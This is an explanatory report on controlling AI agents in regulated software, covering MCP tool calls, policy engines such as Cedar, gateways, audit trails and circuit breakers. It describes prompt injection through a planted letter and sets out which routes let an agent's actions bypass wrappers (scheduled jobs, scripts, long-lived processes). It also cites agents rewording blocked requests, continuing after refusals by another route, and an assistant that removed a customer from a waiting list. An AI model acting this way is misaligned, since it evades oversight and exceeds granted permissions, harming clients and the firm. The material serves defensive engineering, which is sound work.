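# Policy checks, audit trails and circuit breakers for AI agents in trading, healthcare and legal software

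## What surrounds a tool call in regulated software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses successive actions towards a goal. The model produces only text, so it acts through tools, which are named functions that other software runs, such as one that places an order or one that searches a document store. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of these functions with given arguments. Firms build software around these calls that checks each call against a policy, records it, and halts the agent when its behaviour becomes abnormal. Brokers, hospitals and law firms have particular reason to build it because a single call can commit money, change a patient's treatment or reveal a client's confidential information.

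The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a function that takes an observation and returns an action. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* widens it to the model plus everything around it that lets it act. This includes the harness, the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results to it. A wrapper is software between the agent and its tools that checks, records and can block calls. A gateway is a wrapper that runs as a separate network service and carries the tool traffic. Government definitions stress autonomy. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agentic systems as planning, deciding and acting "without human intervention". In regulated products, a person often intervenes in some calls but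 not others, and much of the engineering goes into deciding which.

Consider three agents, invented but ordinary.

- An options agent works for a trading desk that allows at most 100 contracts per order. A trader asks it to protect a holding of 5,000 XYZ shares against a fall in price. It decides to buy 50 put options, each of which gives the holder the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. At $2.40 a share the order costs 50 × 100 × $2.40 = $12,000.
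- A medication agent works in a hospital. It reads a patient's record and proposes an order (drug, dose, route, frequency) for a physician to sign or refuse.
- A documents agent works in a law firm. A lawyer asks for the correspondence about a late delivery, and the agent searches the firm's document store for that client's matter. It alters nothing there. A search that strays into another client's files, however, puts confidential text into the model's input, and from there perhaps into a draft.

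### The path of one call

Take the options order. The trader types the request into an application. The harness sends it to the model together with a list of tools, in which each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. The model answers with a structured block. In the sample in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, such a block holds an identifier, the tool's name and the input values. So far nothing has reached the market. "The model never runs anything on its own," in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*: the application reads the block, runs the function and sends the output back, and the loop repeats until the model stops asking for tools. The guide to OpenAI's *function calling* divides the work in the same way. (There are exceptions. Anthropic runs a few tools, web search among them, on its own servers,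 and those calls have usually finished before the customer's application sees them.)

When the tool belongs to a different program, or a different company, the two sides need a common message format. The usual one is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic popularised from November 2024 and which NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, describes as the de facto standard. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released its current version in July, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. In MCP's vocabulary the application that contains the harness is a host. The host runs one client for each server, and the servers offer the tools. Without the metadata that the protocol also requires, the order travels from client to server roughly like this:

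```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": {
      "contract": "XYZ put, strike 90, expiring 2027-01-15",
      "side": "buy",
      "quantity": 50,
      "limit_price": 2.40
    }
  }
}
```

The server validates the arguments and passes the order to the broker's system, which sends it to an exchange. The server's reply may contain only an order number. It means the broker accepted the order, but the trade may happen a second later, an hour later or never. The harness adds the reply to the conversation, and the model continues.

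| Stage of the options order | What software can check or record | Can anything still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the harness | Who asked, and for which account | Yes; no call exists yet |
| The model returns the structured call | Tool name and exact arguments | Yes; the harness can discard the call |
| The call passes a wrapper or gateway | The same, plus the identity of the calling program | Yes; the wrapper can refuse or hold it |
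| The tool server prepares the order | Arguments, account permissions, the broker's own limits | Yes; the server or broker can reject it |
| The order waits at the exchange | Status of the order | Perhaps; a cancellation may arrive too late |
| The order trades | Price, quantity, time | No; the desk can only trade the other way |

An enforcement point is a place where software can stop the call. There are several on the path to the exchange, and the information available differs between them. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a request over HTTP carries its method and tool name in headers, so a gateway can authorise it without opening the message body. Those headers distinguish placing an order from fetching a quote, but not an order for 50 contracts from one for 5,000. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also lets a server's developers mark chosen arguments for copying into headers, but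 only text, whole numbers and true/false values qualify, which excludes a decimal price. The same specification advises against copying sensitive values, which surely include a patient's name, because every intermediary on the network can read them. Because of these limits on headers, a gateway for this kind of work has to read the body.

MCP does not require anyone to put a policy check on this path. Servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Clients only "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and there "should" always be a person able to deny a call. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, so the work falls to whoever writes the host. The NSA guide cites the project's own documentation, which states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.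 Microsoft likewise complained in an April 2026 post that the protocol has no built-in point at which software evaluates policy before a call runs. Microsoft was introducing a toolkit to fill that gap, so it had a reason to emphasise it, but the protocol's maintainers do not claim otherwise. Both criticisms predate the July version, which tightened authorisation but kept human approval as a "should" rather than a "must".

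### Why neither a prompt nor a log can stop a call

Suppose the trading desk puts a limit of 100 contracts per order in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. The model reads this limit along with the trader's words, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. The instruction makes an oversized order less likely, but nothing compares the quantity in the model's output with 100. If the model confuses the trader's 5,000 shares with 5,000 contracts, the harness receives a well-formed call and runs it, committing the desk to $1.2 million at the same price. A code check that rejects any quantity above 100 before the call runs gives the same result whatever the model has read.

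The documents agent has a worse version of the problem, because other people write much of its input. A letter from the opposing party could include a sentence telling AI tools to search every matter for settlement figures. This is called prompt injection, and it works when the model follows text that arrives as data as if it were an instruction. The model receives the firm's rule and the planted sentence in the same stream of text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the rule. In Microsoft's own tests of prompt-only rules, more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded. A better model may well lower that rate, but a firm with a legal duty needs a limit that always holds. The rule is still worth including in the prompt, because an agent that has it there will propose fewer orders that the check must refuse.

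A log written after a tool call cannot prevent any harm the call does. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. A good log lets an investigator establish what the agent sent, under which rule and with whose approval, but the recipient has already read the email. Some systems write a log entry before they release a call, and refuse to release it if the write fails. This is a sensible design, but the refusal is what stops the call, and the entry still serves only as evidence.

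### Policy check, audit trail, circuit breaker

A policy check evaluates one proposed tool call, using its arguments and any context the rules need, and returns one of three decisions: allow, deny or hold. A hold suspends the call until an authorised person approves or refuses it. The options agent's call for 50 contracts passes, but one for 5,000 does not. The medication agent's calls are normally held because a physician has to sign. The check runs before the action, when there is little to undo if the call is refused.

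The audit trail is the ordered record of calls, decisions, approvals and outcomes that the firm keeps for later examination. It has to include actions that were blocked, as Nian and colleagues show by extending their email example. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, and the agent then reworded the message and got a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record holds only the successful email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around a rule after being blocked.

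The circuit breaker responds to a pattern of behaviour across calls. Suppose the options agent misreads the broker's replies, concludes each time that its order has failed, and sends it again, 40 times in ten minutes. Every order is for 50 contracts, so every order passes the check. If they all trade at $2.40, the desk has bought 2,000 contracts for $480,000 to protect a holding that needed 50. The fault shows up in the order rate or the running total, so a breaker measures such quantities and halts the agent when one of them crosses a threshold. Microsoft acknowledged that its own toolkit, as of April 2026, evaluated calls one at a time and did not yet connect individually permitted calls that together do harm.

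A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, while a kill switch lets a person or a supervising program stop it on command. A firm probably wants both, because a breaker responds only to quantities that somebody thought to measure, and the person who could use the kill switch may be away when the agent sends 40 orders in ten minutes.

### Where the term "circuit breaker" comes from

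A circuit breaker was originally an electrical device that interrupts a current larger than the equipment can safely carry. Unlike a fuse, which must be replaced after it interrupts a current, a breaker can be reset. Thomas Edison described an early form in an 1879 patent application, and the Swiss company Brown, Boveri & Cie patented a miniature breaker similar to today's in 1924. The thermal-magnetic type common in European homes has two triggers. An electromagnet opens the contacts immediately during a large surge, and a strip of two metals, which bends as it warms, opens them when a smaller overload persists. Breakers for AI agents similarly have to deal with both sudden bursts of orders and slow accumulations that burst detectors miss.

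Software engineers borrowed the name "circuit breaker" for a component between a program and a service it depends on. When calls to the service fail too often, the component stops sending them and immediately returns an error, so that it doesn't add to the failing service's load. After a pause, it lets a few trial calls through. Agents need this protection too. Microsoft warns that an agent using MCP may retry calls to a failing tool server so aggressively that it brings down other services, and points out that the protocol has no circuit breaker to prevent this.

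A software circuit breaker monitors the health of the service being called, but with agents the problem is often the caller. All 40 of the options agent's orders succeeded, so a breaker that counts errors would never have tripped. An agent breaker therefore has to measure other things, such as money committed, orders per minute, or the share of a medication agent's proposals that physicians refuse.

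Stock exchanges use the term "circuit breaker" for a pause in trading. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted rules that suspend trading across the market when a share index falls by a set percentage in a day, even if no component has failed. The halt stops sound orders along with panicked ones and gives people time to think. A firm wants something similar when it halts an agent whose behaviour it does not yet understand, and that halt also stops legitimate work. When legitimate behaviour triggers an agent's halt, engineers call it a false trip. Both the firm's breaker and the exchange's can halt an options agent on the same afternoon, and the two have separate thresholds and owners.

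A model-training technique that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output also bears the name "circuit breakers" and is a different thing.

### What regulated work adds

Any company might want these controls, but in trading, medicine and law somebody also has to answer for the tool call. A brokerage firm is responsible for the orders it sends, a physician for the prescriptions she signs, and a lawyer for his filings and his clients' confidentiality, whether or not software did the drafting. An agent holds no licence that a regulator could withdraw. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named "accountability gaps" among the risks of agentic systems when it announced joint guidance with five partner agencies. The gap is partly technical. According to the NSA guide, MCP lets each developer decide whether a session is tied to an identity. A firm could therefore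 have a complete copy of the message that placed an order, but no person's name attached to it.

An ordinary software team uses logs for debugging and can decide how much to keep. A broker, hospital or law firm must also keep records that satisfy outside parties, whose requirements vary by sector. Common practice falls well short of this. The NSA observed that many MCP implementations omit logging entirely or record only minimal operational metadata. An entry showing only that the agent called the order tool at 14:02, for example, would not help anyone decide whether the desk had exceeded its limit. The NSA advises logging every invocation with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, cryptographic hashes of the results.

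Some actions cannot be undone after a tool call. A report from United Nations University proposes that institutions make state-changing actions "interruptible, resumable and reversible", and that they evaluate a deployed agent as a pair of model and harness. Reversibility is a good aim for a draft or a database entry, but a trading desk can only offset a completed trade at the current price, and a nurse cannot take back a dose already given. MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated request has no further effect, according to the NSA, so a harness that retries after a lost reply may buy the same options twice.

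The last point at which an action can easily be refused differs between the three agents. For the medication agent, it is the physician's signature, because until then the order is only a proposal. For the options agent, it is just before the order leaves the firm. The documents agent leaves the least room, because reading another client's letter into the model's input already discloses it to the agent. A wrapper that allows every read and checks only writes would miss this disclosure.

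## Where the wrapper sits and which actions it misses

The trading desk's limit of 100 contracts stops an oversized order only if the order passes through the code that enforces the limit. That code can sit in a library inside the agent's program, in the harness's permission system, in a gateway on the network, or in the operating system's kernel, the core through which every program opens files, starts other programs and uses the network. Code closer to the model has more information about what a call means, but it misses more actions than code in the kernel. No position does well on both counts, so a firm also has to block the routes that bypass the one it picks.

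### Four positions for the check

A library patched into the agent's code replaces each tool function with a version that runs the policy check first. The check receives the options agent's quantity as a number, with no message to parse, and adds no network traffic. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured a mean of about 0.016 milliseconds for a local policy check, but cautions that this figure does not estimate added overhead. If a developer adds a second order function and forgets to wrap it, orders sent through it are not checked. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes this weakness as inherent in any enforcement point that relies on placement. The library also runs in the same process as the tools, so a tool that runs arbitrary code could perhaps alter the rules there. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) judges competing designs partly by whether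 the agent can read, change or bypass the policy's state.

The harness's own permission system checks calls as the harness dispatches them. It has access to the session so far, covers tools that never touch the network, such as a shell command, and adds no network hop. However, a firm has to maintain the rules separately for every harness it runs, and the system doesn't check what a tool does once it starts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forbidden command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. Similarly, if the options agent may run Python, it can write a script that sends orders straight to the broker, and the harness checks only the command that starts the script.

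A gateway reads the complete message of each call that passes through it, whichever harness made the call, and gives the firm one place to keep its rules. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes PayPal's tool proxy, which sits in front of more than 100 internal tool servers with over 2,000 tools and can limit a user to some of them. But a harness can also start a tool server on its own machine and communicate with it through a local pipe. The gateway never receives that traffic, nor any connection that the agent's code opens directly.

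A gateway adds latency because calls make an extra network hop. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured a median of 0.39 milliseconds for an HTTP exchange within one machine, but only estimated the 62 milliseconds it gives for a remote exchange through a proxy. In *Cartograph* (2026), the gateway added about 5 milliseconds to calls that already spent about 650 milliseconds starting the tool server and completing the handshake. *GatewayBench* (2026) recorded up to 5.4 seconds per call in tests with GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded, but that gateway returned long lists of tools each time the agent searched for one. According to *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to answer, so latency is usually a poor reason to leave the gateway out.

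A control in the kernel also covers scripts and child processes, because they can open files and connections only through the kernel. ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs at chosen points in the kernel, called hooks. In its developers' tests, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times more policy violations than the alternatives, which included filters on prompts and on tool calls. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and a heavy software build by up to 8.4%. However, a hook can read only file paths, network addresses and which process started which. It cannot distinguish an options order for 50 contracts from one for 5,000, because both appear as traffic to an address.

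*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and passes unfamiliar ones to a language model, which judges them against the task and the tool call behind them. It can therefore block one harmful operation inside a tool's run and let the rest proceed. But it again relies on a model's fallible judgement, which a fixed limit was supposed to avoid.

### What guardscope measured

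Vendors describe what their controls check, but an independent record of what they miss is harder to find. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to produce one. They list 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, and eight designs:

- no control at all
- a plain gateway for tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP
- the same gateway on a network that blocks other outbound connections
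- that arrangement with local tool servers routed through the gateway too
- the harness's permission system
- harness permissions with a gateway in front
- a policy engine inside the agent's process, which corresponds to the library above
- enforcement in the kernel

For each combination of path and design, they worked out whether the control would check the action. Four of the designs show the pattern. "Depends" means the answer depends on how a firm has set up its system.

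| Path from agent to effect | Plain gateway | Gateway for all tool servers, other outbound traffic blocked | Harness permissions | Kernel position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| File or socket operation issued directly by the harness process | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Program that the harness launches | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
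| Direct network connection | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| Request to a helper program on the same machine | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server over a local pipe | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server over another local channel | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
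| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| Process that outlives the call | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | Missed | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Request from the tool server back to the harness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

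A plain gateway checks one of the 15 paths. Harness permissions and a policy engine in the agent's process check the same five. The kernel position could check 13. Every design short of the kernel position misses five paths: direct file and socket operations, requests to local helpers, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive their call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Suppose the options agent schedules a script for the next morning's market open. The scheduler runs the script outside the harness, where nothing checks the orders it sends.

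For the documents agent, the main concern is protocol requests other than tool calls. MCP lets a server offer documents as "resources", which an MCP client reads with a different request from the one that calls a tool. If the firm's gateway evaluates only tool calls, a letter from another client's legal matter can pass through it unexamined.

To test the derivation, Toyoda and colleagues built all eight designs and ran a fixed set of 15 actions on each. The actions cover only four of the paths. A script replayed them through a real harness, without a language model, while a separate eBPF sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened in the kernel. The researchers compared each control's own log with the sensor's record, then classed each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by a mechanism outside the policy. They counted a denial only if the kernel record confirmed that the action had not occurred.

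The runs matched the derivation on the paths they tested. Harness permissions with a gateway in front checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which were file writes, process launches, direct connections and attempts to read credentials. The two direct connections failed in the design that blocked outbound traffic. The plain gateway gave the same results on two independently written harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, so the misses probably come from the gateway's position rather than a quirk of one harness.

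ActPlane, the kernel tool, did much worse than a tool in the kernel could do. It checked and allowed six actions, denied one by killing a process at launch, and missed eight. The missed actions were all seven tool calls and one message sent by UDP, a simple network protocol for which ActPlane had a documented gap. The figure of 13 assumes a hook on every channel that matters, but ActPlane's hooks didn't cover the channels that carry tool calls. Its programs also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the researchers tried.

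In separate runs, the harness and gateway checked the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the harness and gateway missed. Together, they would have missed only the UDP message. Toyoda and colleagues did not run this combination, but they recommend pairing harness enforcement with kernel monitoring. Adding a gateway to harness permissions gave the policy more information but did not cover any additional paths.

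These results measure only coverage. "Checked" means an action crossed an enforcement point, so an order for 5,000 contracts counts as checked even if a badly written rule lets it through. The results for 11 of the 15 paths, including every cell marked "depends", rest on analysis alone. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and nobody has shown that it is complete. A capable agent might also search for a way around a refusal, which the replayed actions did not test.

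Another case shows why coverage claims need testing. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with a tool gateway in its kernel, claimed that the system checked all 123 paths. The author later rebuilt the test, found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43, and withdrew the claim. A firm buying a wrapper could reasonably ask the vendor for a list of paths that includes the unchecked ones.

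### Closing the routes around the wrapper

The easiest measure is to give the agent fewer ways to act. Several of the paths the wrapper misses require a tool that can run commands or code. A documents agent with only a search tool has no obvious way to schedule a job or leave a process running.

Default-deny outbound networking lets the agent's machine connect directly only to a short list of destinations, ideally little more than the gateway and the model provider, so a script that tries the broker's address fails to connect. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes (a system for running software in containers), combines network rules with a gateway in front of all tool servers. *Stop Means Stop* points out that forcing traffic through a gate covers every effect that leaves over the network, such as an email or a payment, but not files,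 shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine. Controlling those requires restrictions in the kernel.

Credential brokering limits the damage from any paths that remain around the gateway. If only the gateway holds the brokerage's key, a script that reaches the brokerage directly still cannot log in. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal does this for model traffic. An application presents an internal credential, and the gateway fetches the outside provider's credential, uses it and never returns it. The same arrangement suits tools. It matters that no copy of the credential stays on the agent's machine, since the credential-reading actions in the guardscope runs passed both the harness's permissions and the gateway unchecked. The drawback is that an attacker who takes over the gateway can use every key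 it can fetch.

The gateway also has to know which agent is calling. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six national cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that developers give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates, and that operators refuse any agent missing from a trusted registry. It gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because they record the payments under a trusted agent's name.

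When an agent acts for someone, its requests should still identify that person. PayPal issues tokens that separately name the signed-in user and the platform acting for that user. The platform cannot choose which user the token names. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a similar design for security teams at financial firms. In their design, every request carries a record of the organisation, user, role, permitted tools and expiry time. Components may narrow these permissions but never widen them, and the system refuses any request without this record. The researchers have not yet validated the design in production.

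Permissions should be narrow and should expire. For the options agent, that could mean a credential that allows purchases of XYZ puts for one account, up to 100 contracts, for the next ten minutes. The six agencies advise credentials that expire when the job is complete, and a fresh policy decision for each request. They warn about stale approvals, giving the example of a customer-support agent that relies on cached authorisations after an attacker has compromised one of its components. AgentBouncer runs some of this risk because it keeps an approval for the rest of the agent's run and can extend it to everything beneath a resource, such as all the files in a folder. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-bound credentials so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity". Such credentials also make an agent easier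 to halt, because its access runs out even if nobody revokes it.

Hiding a tool from the model does not remove the agent's permission to use it. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* leaves forbidden tools out of the model's tool list, then checks the agent's role again when it calls a tool, in case the model invented a forbidden tool's name or picked it up from planted text.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied its guidance to a real case that ABC News had reported. A user wanted a gym booking, and an AI assistant with access to the gym's booking system reserved classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A permission limited to the user's own bookings would have stopped the removal, however the agent interpreted its task.

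The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An options order, a medication proposal and a search through clients' letters are hard to describe that way. A firm that deploys agents for such work can follow every technical recommendation in the document and still go against the agencies' advice.

### When the wrapper is down

Once every call has to pass through the gateway, an outage there affects every tool. A system fails closed if it refuses calls when the check is unavailable, and fails open if it lets them through. For each component, Sasidharan and colleagues asked what should happen to a request if that component breaks. At PayPal, access control and data protection fail closed, so the system refuses a request if the service that decides on access is down or a scan for sensitive data cannot finish. The metrics service fails open, because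 losing measurements is better than losing the whole service. An audit trail that the law requires may need to fail closed.

If the gateway fails closed, the agent is down whenever the gateway is. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, which would mean about five minutes of downtime a year. At 99.9%, downtime would be nearly nine hours a year, and for a trading desk some of that may fall while the market is open.

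When an update to its rules fails to load, PayPal keeps using the last version that worked. This is sensible for most rules, but it can leave an urgent ban unenforced. Suppose the trading firm's compliance department bans trades in XYZ at 10:00 and the update fails. The gateway continues to approve XYZ orders under the morning's rules, and all its checks appear healthy. It would help to give the rules a maximum age, after which the gateway refuses orders until it has a current version.

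The right choice depends on how much harm a refusal can do, which can differ between two tools of the same agent. If the options agent cannot place an order, the desk's shares stay unprotected until a trader buys the puts by hand. That may be expensive, but the firm knows about it and can act. If the agent cannot cancel an order, the order stays at the exchange and may trade at a price the firm no longer wants. Blocking a cancellation can therefore increase the firm's risk, so the desk needs a way to cancel that does not depend on the gateway. The desk still shouldn't let every cancellation through unchecked, because cancelling a protective order can also do harm.

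The document search should fail closed. A lawyer can wait or search by hand, whereas one unchecked search may disclose another client's letter. For the medication agent, the danger comes after a refusal. If the gateway is down when the agent requests the patient's allergies, no data leaks. But if the harness passes the error to the model and carries on, the physician may receive a plausible order drafted without the allergy list. The six agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain, and that they keep partial function when some functions fail. If the allergy list is missing, the agent should stop and escalate the medication order. It could still do work that doesn't depend on the list, such as drafting an appointment letter.

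A wrapper can also fail open by accident, when the program is running but its rules have not loaded. To guard against this in their tests, Toyoda and colleagues sent an action that the policy had to deny before each run, and continued only after the control had refused it and recorded the refusal. A firm could do the same whenever it starts or updates a gateway, for instance with a 5,000-contract order addressed to a dummy account.

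An outage is hardest to handle in the middle of a call. If the gateway crashes after forwarding the options order but before returning the broker's reply, the harness receives an error that may look the same as a refusal. Because a retry could duplicate the order, the harness should first check with the broker whether the original exists, and refer the decision to a trader if it gets no clear answer.

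## How one tool call is allowed, refused or held for a person

When a call reaches an enforcement point, the wrapper has to turn a block of text written by a model into one of three decisions: allow, deny or hold. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, publish the algorithm that their open-source harness uses, and most policy checks follow roughly the same order. For the order of 50 XYZ puts, the steps are these:

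1. The wrapper parses the call and normalises it, rewriting equivalent inputs in one standard form. The agent named the contract as "XYZ put, strike 90, expiring 2027-01-15". A rule about XYZ needs the underlying share as a separate field, so the wrapper splits the text into share, type, strike and date.
2. It validates the result against the tool's schema. A quantity of "fifty" or −50 fails here, and the wrapper rejects the call without consulting any rule.
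3. It attaches identity and other trusted context, such as the signed-in trader, her role, the account and the time. These facts must come from the firm's own systems. If the role were an argument of the call, the model could claim any role it liked.
4. It evaluates the rules.
5. It returns allow, deny or hold.
6. If the call doesn't run, the harness tells the model why.

The last step needs care. A refusal such as "Quantity exceeds 100" helps an agent that has confused shares with contracts, but the agent can also infer that 50 orders of 100 would pass. Only a rule that takes earlier calls into account can stop that. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another route. A refusal should therefore state whether the agent may correct the call or must stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is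 now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a cruder safeguard in the company's coding agent. After an automatic check blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Two conventions determine what happens in step 4 when no rule applies or several do. Under default deny, the check refuses any call that no rule expressly permits. Under the second convention, one matching prohibition overrides any number of matching permissions. Agentao doesn't follow either convention throughout. It checks a few fixed prohibitions first, then applies the first of the firm's own rules that matches, so a broad permission placed above a narrow ban cancels the ban. If nothing matches, Agentao asks a person when the tool's developer has marked the tool as needing confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

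### A rule written in Cedar

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), builds in both conventions. A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it affects, and the context, which can hold the call's arguments. The first rule below is the desk's limit, and the second is a ban on XYZ that the compliance department adds at 10:00.

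```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"place_order",
  resource == Account::"options-desk"
)
when {
  principal.role == "options-trader" &&
  context.quantity <= 100
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"place_order",
  resource
)
when { context.underlying == "XYZ" };
```

Suppose an options trader is signed in and her agent proposes these orders:

| Proposed order | Limit rule | Ban on XYZ | Decision |
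|---|---|---|---|
| 50 XYZ puts at 09:30 | Satisfied | Not yet in force | Allow |
| 5,000 XYZ puts at 09:30 | Not satisfied | Not yet in force | Deny, because nothing permits it |
| 50 XYZ puts at 10:30 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Deny, because the ban overrides |
| 50 XYZ puts at 10:30, with the "underlying" field missing | Satisfied | Error, so Cedar skips it | Allow |

The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. AWS says it has proved this by automated reasoning, along with default deny and the override. The compliance team can add its ban without reading anyone else's permissions.

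The last row is dangerous because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error and decides on the rest. According to Cedar's documentation, one faulty rule among a hundred could otherwise make an application refuse every request. But if the faulty rule is a ban, skipping it lets the banned order through, whereas skipping a faulty permission only removes access. Cedar lists the errors alongside its decision, so a trading wrapper can refuse any call that produced one. A schema in step 2 that requires the field would catch the same mistake earlier.

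Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, so the wrapper can send it two requests to determine whether to hold an order. If the desk wanted a person to approve anything above 20 contracts, the first request would check whether the trader may place the order without approval. If Cedar denied that, the second would check whether she may place it with approval, and the wrapper would hold the order if Cedar allowed it.

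Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, is more general than Cedar. A Rego rule can return any structured value, including "hold" and a reason, so one query is enough. But the policy author has to write the default and decide how conflicting rules combine, both of which are built into Cedar. Rego suits firms that want one language for agents, servers and networks, while Cedar is probably easier for a compliance officer to read.

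### Two deployed policy engines

AWS offers Cedar rules for agents as a managed service, Policy in AgentCore. The service evaluates the rules at a gateway, outside the agent's code, and became generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The sample rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* permits refunds below $200 to users with the role "refund-agent". The gateway reads the role from the user's sign-in token and the amount from the tool's arguments. It therefore allows a $150 refund but refuses one of exactly $200. Such limits are easy to get wrong. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500.

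A firm can run AgentCore's rules in a mode that only logs decisions, to find out how many legitimate calls a new rule would refuse. The firm can also describe a rule in English and have a language model draft it in Cedar. The service compares the draft with the tool's schema, then uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These checks won't catch a draft that permits 100 contracts when the compliance officer meant 100 shares, so somebody who knows the rule's purpose still has to read it.

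In June AWS added detectors to the service that check for several kinds of content, including prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A detector only estimates whether text is harmful, so it can't replace a fixed limit.

Microsoft offered its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit as a remedy for MCP's missing checkpoint. The toolkit accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a plain configuration format, and can allow a call, deny it or require approval. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) reports that 99% of evaluations take less than 0.1 milliseconds, excluding network traffic and identity checks between agents.

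According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit denies a call if evaluation produces an error, but allows every call if no rules are loaded. If a developer forgets the rule files, the dashboard still displays "governed" even though the agent has no limits. In another post, Microsoft describes how a typing error in a rule file could silently disable every prohibition. A firm in regulated work should use the toolkit's strict mode, which denies calls by default, so that if the rule files go missing, the agent stops working and somebody notices.

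### AEGIS and the trouble with known attacks

Cedar rules state what a caller may do, while AEGIS, an open-source firewall for agents, mainly looks for signs of attack in each tool call's arguments. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a design in which a library in the agent's program intercepts each call, sends it to a gateway and waits for a reply. The gateway then processes the call in three stages.

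The gateway first extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested inside lists and objects, down to 32 levels and up to 10,000 strings. It searches this deeply because attackers can bury a harmful command where a checker that reads only the top level would miss it. If the arguments exceed either limit, the gateway marks the call as suspicious.

Next, it compares the text with 22 patterns. Seven detect SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Four detect file paths that lead outside a permitted folder, four detect injected shell commands, and three detect phrases typical of prompt injection. Two detect sensitive files such as stored passwords, one detects large uploads to outside addresses, and one detects personal data. The content counts for more than the tool's name, so a destructive query is still treated as destructive if the tool is called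 "notes".

The third stage validates the call against the firm's own policies, which are written in JSON Schema, the notation tools commonly use to describe their arguments. A violation blocks the call. A call that breaks no policy but scores as high or critical risk goes to a person, and anything else runs. AEGIS therefore does not deny calls by default. An order for 5,000 contracts contains no suspicious text, so it would pass unless the desk had written a schema that capped orders at 100.

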